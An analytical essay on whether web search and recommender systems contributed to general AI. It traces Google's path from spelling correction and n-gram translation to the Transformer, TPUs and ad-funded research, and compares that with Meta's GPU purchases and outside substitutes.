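General models now do much of the AI research work that collections of narrow programs never did without people. The contribution claim, that search engines helped bring about those models, may still be true. Much of the relevant history took place at Google, which built a search engine before it built large language models, but that order alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

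### The case for continuity

Kurzweil wrote that strong AI "is not a separate endeavor" from narrow AI. He expected narrow systems to gradually become less narrow, culminating in strong AI. On this view, a search engine that learns to correct spelling, then to translate and then to answer questions is moving toward general AI, even if no single improvement looks dramatic. A 2010 article on the website Singularity Hub described another route, in which separate narrow systems combine.

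Google's founders had a similar idea early on. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Larry Page said in a 2000 interview, published by the Academy of Achievement as *Larry Page*. He reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, so it could answer almost any question, because almost everything is on the web. He said Google was "nowhere near" this but could get "incrementally closer".

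Page's argument falls a little short of general AI. A machine that understood the whole web could answer any question whose answer somebody had already published, but a general AI would also have to work on questions that nobody has answered. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has since described the company's aim more broadly. He said in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, that Google organises information and also creates new information with some guidance from the user.

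Karaman, in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Search Engines (AIESE) and the Implications*, directly connected search engines with the singularity and proposed a four-stage model of how they would evolve. But in his account search engines are among the first to benefit from better AI, whereas for search to count as a step toward general AI, search engines would have to improve AI. His main worries are that personalised results will give each user a different picture of the world, and that a government could use a national search engine to limit what its critics can find. Both dangers are real, but neither explains how search would lead to general AI.

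### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this kind of reasoning was a mistake. Borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he called it the "first-step fallacy," the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

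A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch, but it can't climb past the top of the tree, and better climbing doesn't lead to a rocket. Steady progress so far is therefore poor evidence that a method will reach its goal.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the objection to narrow AI. She gave three examples of systems people had called steps toward something much bigger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She thought they lacked common sense, which no one knew how to give to a machine. Common sense includes what infants know about space, time and causes, and the ability to use that knowledge in unfamiliar situations.

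She also pointed to earlier disappointments. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems from rules that specialists wrote down. These programs often failed in new situations, because the specialists also relied on knowledge they weren't aware of having. Later systems learned from data instead, but they often learned shortcuts, patterns that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. A program could beat people on a reading test without being able to read well in general.

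A search engine is an easy target for this objection, because nothing it does to rank pages helps it with any other task.

### How the predictions have fared

Mitchell was right about two of her three examples, Deep Blue and Watson. Both were famous successes, but neither became the basis of today's general models. GPT-3 did, and OpenAI built its successors by extending the same approach. Calling GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence was therefore much closer to the truth than Mitchell suggested.

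The difference may come from how the systems got their abilities. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of AI research, one that used logic and one that used statistics. Deep Blue relied heavily on chess knowledge that people had built into it, which doesn't help with other tasks such as translating French. GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and engineers can use the same procedure on text about any subject.

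In mid-2021 Mitchell expected the field's cycle of optimism and disappointment to continue, but investment and abilities have both grown quickly since then. One of her examples of optimism was a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. People still dispute whether it has, but the prediction looks far less reckless than it did when she quoted it. Her warning that a test may not measure the ability it is named after doesn't depend on any forecast, and it still applies.

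Kurzweil was right that systems would become less narrow, but mostly wrong about how. Engineers built today's models by training each one on enormous amounts of text, rather than by gradually broadening a ranking program or combining a map service with a chess engine. These models now use narrow systems as tools.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the usual division of AI into narrow and general leaves out a stage between them, and that pursuing general AI directly is premature until the intermediate abilities exist. It describes narrow systems as brittle and in need of a lot of tuning. Search ranking fits that description well, as Google's trouble with content farms showed.

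The general argument doesn't settle whether search engines were a step toward general AI, so the details of the history matter. An earlier technology can relate to a later one in three ways. Engineers may extend its method, as they did when they developed small rockets into bigger ones. It may supply a resource, such as money or data, to a project that works quite differently. Or it may come first without contributing to the later one.

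### The method came through language

The clearest case of an extended method began with spelling correction. Noam Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000 and soon built a program to correct misspelled searches. Dean remembers typing "scrumbled uggs Bundict" and getting "scrambled eggs benedict". The program used a language model, which estimates how likely a word is to follow the words before it.

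Translation required a much bigger one. A Google team entered a yearly contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Entrants received 500 sentences on Monday and had to return the translations by Friday. Google won by a wide margin, but its system took 12 hours to translate one sentence because it had to look up data on disk about 100,000 times for each word. Dean spent two or three months helping the team compress the data and hold it in the memory of 200 machines. After that, a sentence took about a tenth of a second.

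The data were counts of how often every sequence of five words occurred in 2 trillion words of web text. A model of this kind, called an n-gram model, estimates the chance of the next word as

$$P(w_5 \mid w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4) \approx \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4 w_5)}{\text{count}(w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4)}$$

If "I really like this" occurs 340 times on the web and "I really like this restaurant" occurs 17 times, the estimated chance that "restaurant" comes next is 17 ÷ 340, or 5%.

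The n-gram model works well for common phrases, but words more than four back have no effect on its predictions. Its table also treats "restaurant" and "café" as unrelated entries, so data about one doesn't help with the other. Shazeer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he never expected n-gram models to be artificial intelligence.

He did think so about neural networks trained on the same task. Predicting the next word is easy to describe, the web supplies trillions of examples, and a system that did it extremely well could do almost anything. For example, a system has to be able to do the mathematics to reliably predict the last line of a proof.

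Today's models therefore perform the same task as the spelling corrector, but with a different method. The amount of text grew less than one might expect. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than eight times the size of Google's 2007 collection, which produced a good translator and nothing resembling general AI. Web text was clearly useful, but most of the difference must have come from better methods and far more computing.

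The most important new method was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). According to NVIDIA, the team wanted to overcome the limits of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step can't start until the previous one finishes, and information from early words can fade.

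A Transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it uses a technique called attention to calculate how relevant every other word is and combine information from them in proportion. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when processing "it".

This also makes better use of the hardware. Shazeer explained in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that a chip working on one item at a time can spend 99% of its time fetching the network's weights from memory. A chip processing a whole sequence at once can use each weight many times per fetch.

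The team tested the Transformer on translation and on parsing, or working out the grammar of a sentence. Google Research said in its announcement, *Transformer*, that the company was already trying the design on images and video. NBC DFW reports that Google Translate began using it in 2018, and that co-author Illia Polosukhin called the result a "massive improvement". OpenAI built its GPT models on the same design, and the T stands for Transformer.

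Here, researchers extended a method developed for one narrow task until it supported general models. Dreyfus's objection doesn't work against this case, partly because the methods became general several years before any one system did. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Dean recalled that from about 2012 the same approach to neural networks was working for vision, speech and language.

But the narrow task that led to the Transformer was translation, not search. PageRank, click counting and video recommenders contributed nothing obvious to its design. Google later used language models to improve its search ranking, so in that case search benefited from the method rather than contributing to it.

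### Money, computers and chips

Search contributed much more as a business. Google began selling advertisements linked to search terms in 2000. Page put search advertising at $80 million a year at that time, which Fortune (2025) compares with just under $200 billion in 2024. According to Academy of Achievement, advertising at one point brought in 99% of Google's revenue, so the company had little other revenue to pay for research. In 2011 it started Google Brain, a project to build very large neural networks.

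This money affected Shazeer's own career. He took the job at Google intending to save enough to leave and work on AI by himself, then found that he could do the research there.

Google also had many computers and engineers who knew how to make them work together. An early Google Brain experiment trained a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 2,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The frames were unlabeled, yet one of the network's artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces. Dean thought the network was about 50 times larger than any before it. It beat the previous best result on a test with 20,000 image categories by 60% in relative terms, which convinced him that building larger networks was worth pursuing.

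The idea of training large neural networks on many processors was much older than Google. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, Dean split the training of a neural network across 32 processors, which he hoped would be enough to train impressive networks. He later found that they needed about a million times more computing power. Search helped to pay for enough processors to try the idea.

Google's own AI chips are more directly connected to search. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) traces them to a 2013 projection that Google's data centres would have to do twice as much computing if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised their speech. Engineers therefore designed the TPU, a chip that did little except multiply matrices of 8-bit whole numbers. Such a number can take only 256 values, but neural networks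 tolerate the rounding, and simpler arithmetic lets more multipliers fit on the chip. The first version only ran networks that were already trained, but Google trains its Gemini models on later versions.

Click data probably did little for general AI. A record that 4,000 people chose the third result is useful for ranking, but it contains no sentences for a language model to learn from. The training text came from web pages, which people wrote mostly for others to read and search engines then collected. Mitchell names huge collections of web data as one reason deep learning took off around 2010, along with fast parallel chips and better training methods.

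### Meta's extra order

Recommender systems contributed through graphics processors that Meta bought to recommend videos, not to build general AI. Facebook and Instagram used to rank posts mainly from people and pages a user followed. To compete with TikTok, Meta started recommending short videos, called Reels, from strangers as well. This increased the number of items it could show someone from thousands to hundreds of millions, and Meta didn't have enough processors to train the models it needed.

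In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had decided never to be short of processors again. He ordered enough for Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order for a use he couldn't yet foresee. He guessed that it would involve training large models, probably to do with content.

By the time of the interview, Meta was training its largest models on two clusters of about 22,000 to 24,000 processors each. Together they made up roughly 13% of the 350,000 it expected to own by the end of the year, and much of the rest went to Reels and the feeds. Zuckerberg called the extra order a very good decision in retrospect, but he didn't say that chips bought for Reels had trained Llama. Recommendation gave Meta a reason to buy chips early and to buy more than it needed, but Llama's method did not come from recommendation.

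Work on limited products also changed what Meta thought it had to build. Zuckerberg said the company first assumed an assistant for customer service and social apps might not need general AI. It gave programming a low priority in Llama 2 because few people ask programming questions on WhatsApp. It then found that training on code improved a model's reasoning about other subjects, and that helping a customer who doesn't know what to ask for takes several steps of reasoning. He concluded that Meta had to "solve general intelligence" to make good products.

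This supports Kurzweil's view better than anything in the history of ranking, because a company trying to improve a limited product had a commercial reason to make the model behind it broader. But that reason applied to chatbots. A video recommender can earn billions without being able to hold a conversation, so companies were never under the same pressure to make recommenders general.

### Could the same things have come from elsewhere?

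The table sorts these contributions and suggests where AI researchers might have found a substitute if search and recommendation had never become large businesses.

| Contribution | Kind of step | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, click counts and video ranking | Predecessor | None needed |
| Predicting words, for spelling and translation | Task kept, method replaced | University research on speech and translation |
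| The Transformer | Method extended | Similar work on attention elsewhere |
| Advertising revenue | Resource | Software and cloud companies, investors, governments |
| Collections of web text | Resource | Independent crawls of the web |
| Data-centre software and TPUs | Resource | Cloud computing and graphics chips |
| Meta's extra processors | Resource | A later order |

Evidence supports several of the substitutes. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), did at least as much as Google's cat experiment to persuade researchers that large networks worked.

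Even the Transformer needed surprisingly little of Google's computing power. Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest version in three and a half days on a single machine with eight NVIDIA graphics processors, which many universities could have afforded. The attention mechanism also came from outside the company. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) had used it for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, although they added it to a recurrent network instead of replacing the network with it.

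Shazeer thinks the Transformer was to some extent "in the air", though some group still had to build it. At an event NVIDIA describes, he compared recurrent networks to steam engines and said people could have had the industrial revolution with steam alone, "but it would just have been a pain". Even while praising his own invention, he described the alternative as slower, not impossible.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the front of the field without first owning a search engine. OpenAI took 60% of GPT-3's training mix from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. It trained the model on a cluster from Microsoft, which runs Bing but earns most of its money from other software and cloud services. Both laboratories depended on the Transformer, a design Google had published for anyone to use. If Google had kept it secret, both would have had to wait until somebody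 else thought of it.

Government money is a less convincing substitute by itself. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative both spent heavily on AI, and Mitchell counts both among that decade's failed hopes. There was no web to learn from yet, and according to Dean, computers were still far too slow. A similar programme in 2010 would have had a better chance. Dean credits general improvements in chips, which didn't depend on Google, with making neural networks practical between about 2008 and 2010.

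On this record, search contributed to progress toward general AI mainly by supplying resources. Its money and computers let researchers try expensive ideas early, and its owner employed many of the people who had those ideas. Most of the methods that researchers later extended came from work on translation. Web ranking and video recommendation mostly preceded later AI systems without supplying their methods.

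It is very hard to say how much sooner general models arrived because of search, and nobody seems to have measured it. Since search had substitutes, its absence would more plausibly have delayed them by some years than by several decades. Saving a few years would still be a real contribution, but by the same standard video games contributed too, since players paid for the development of the graphics chips that so much of this research ran on.
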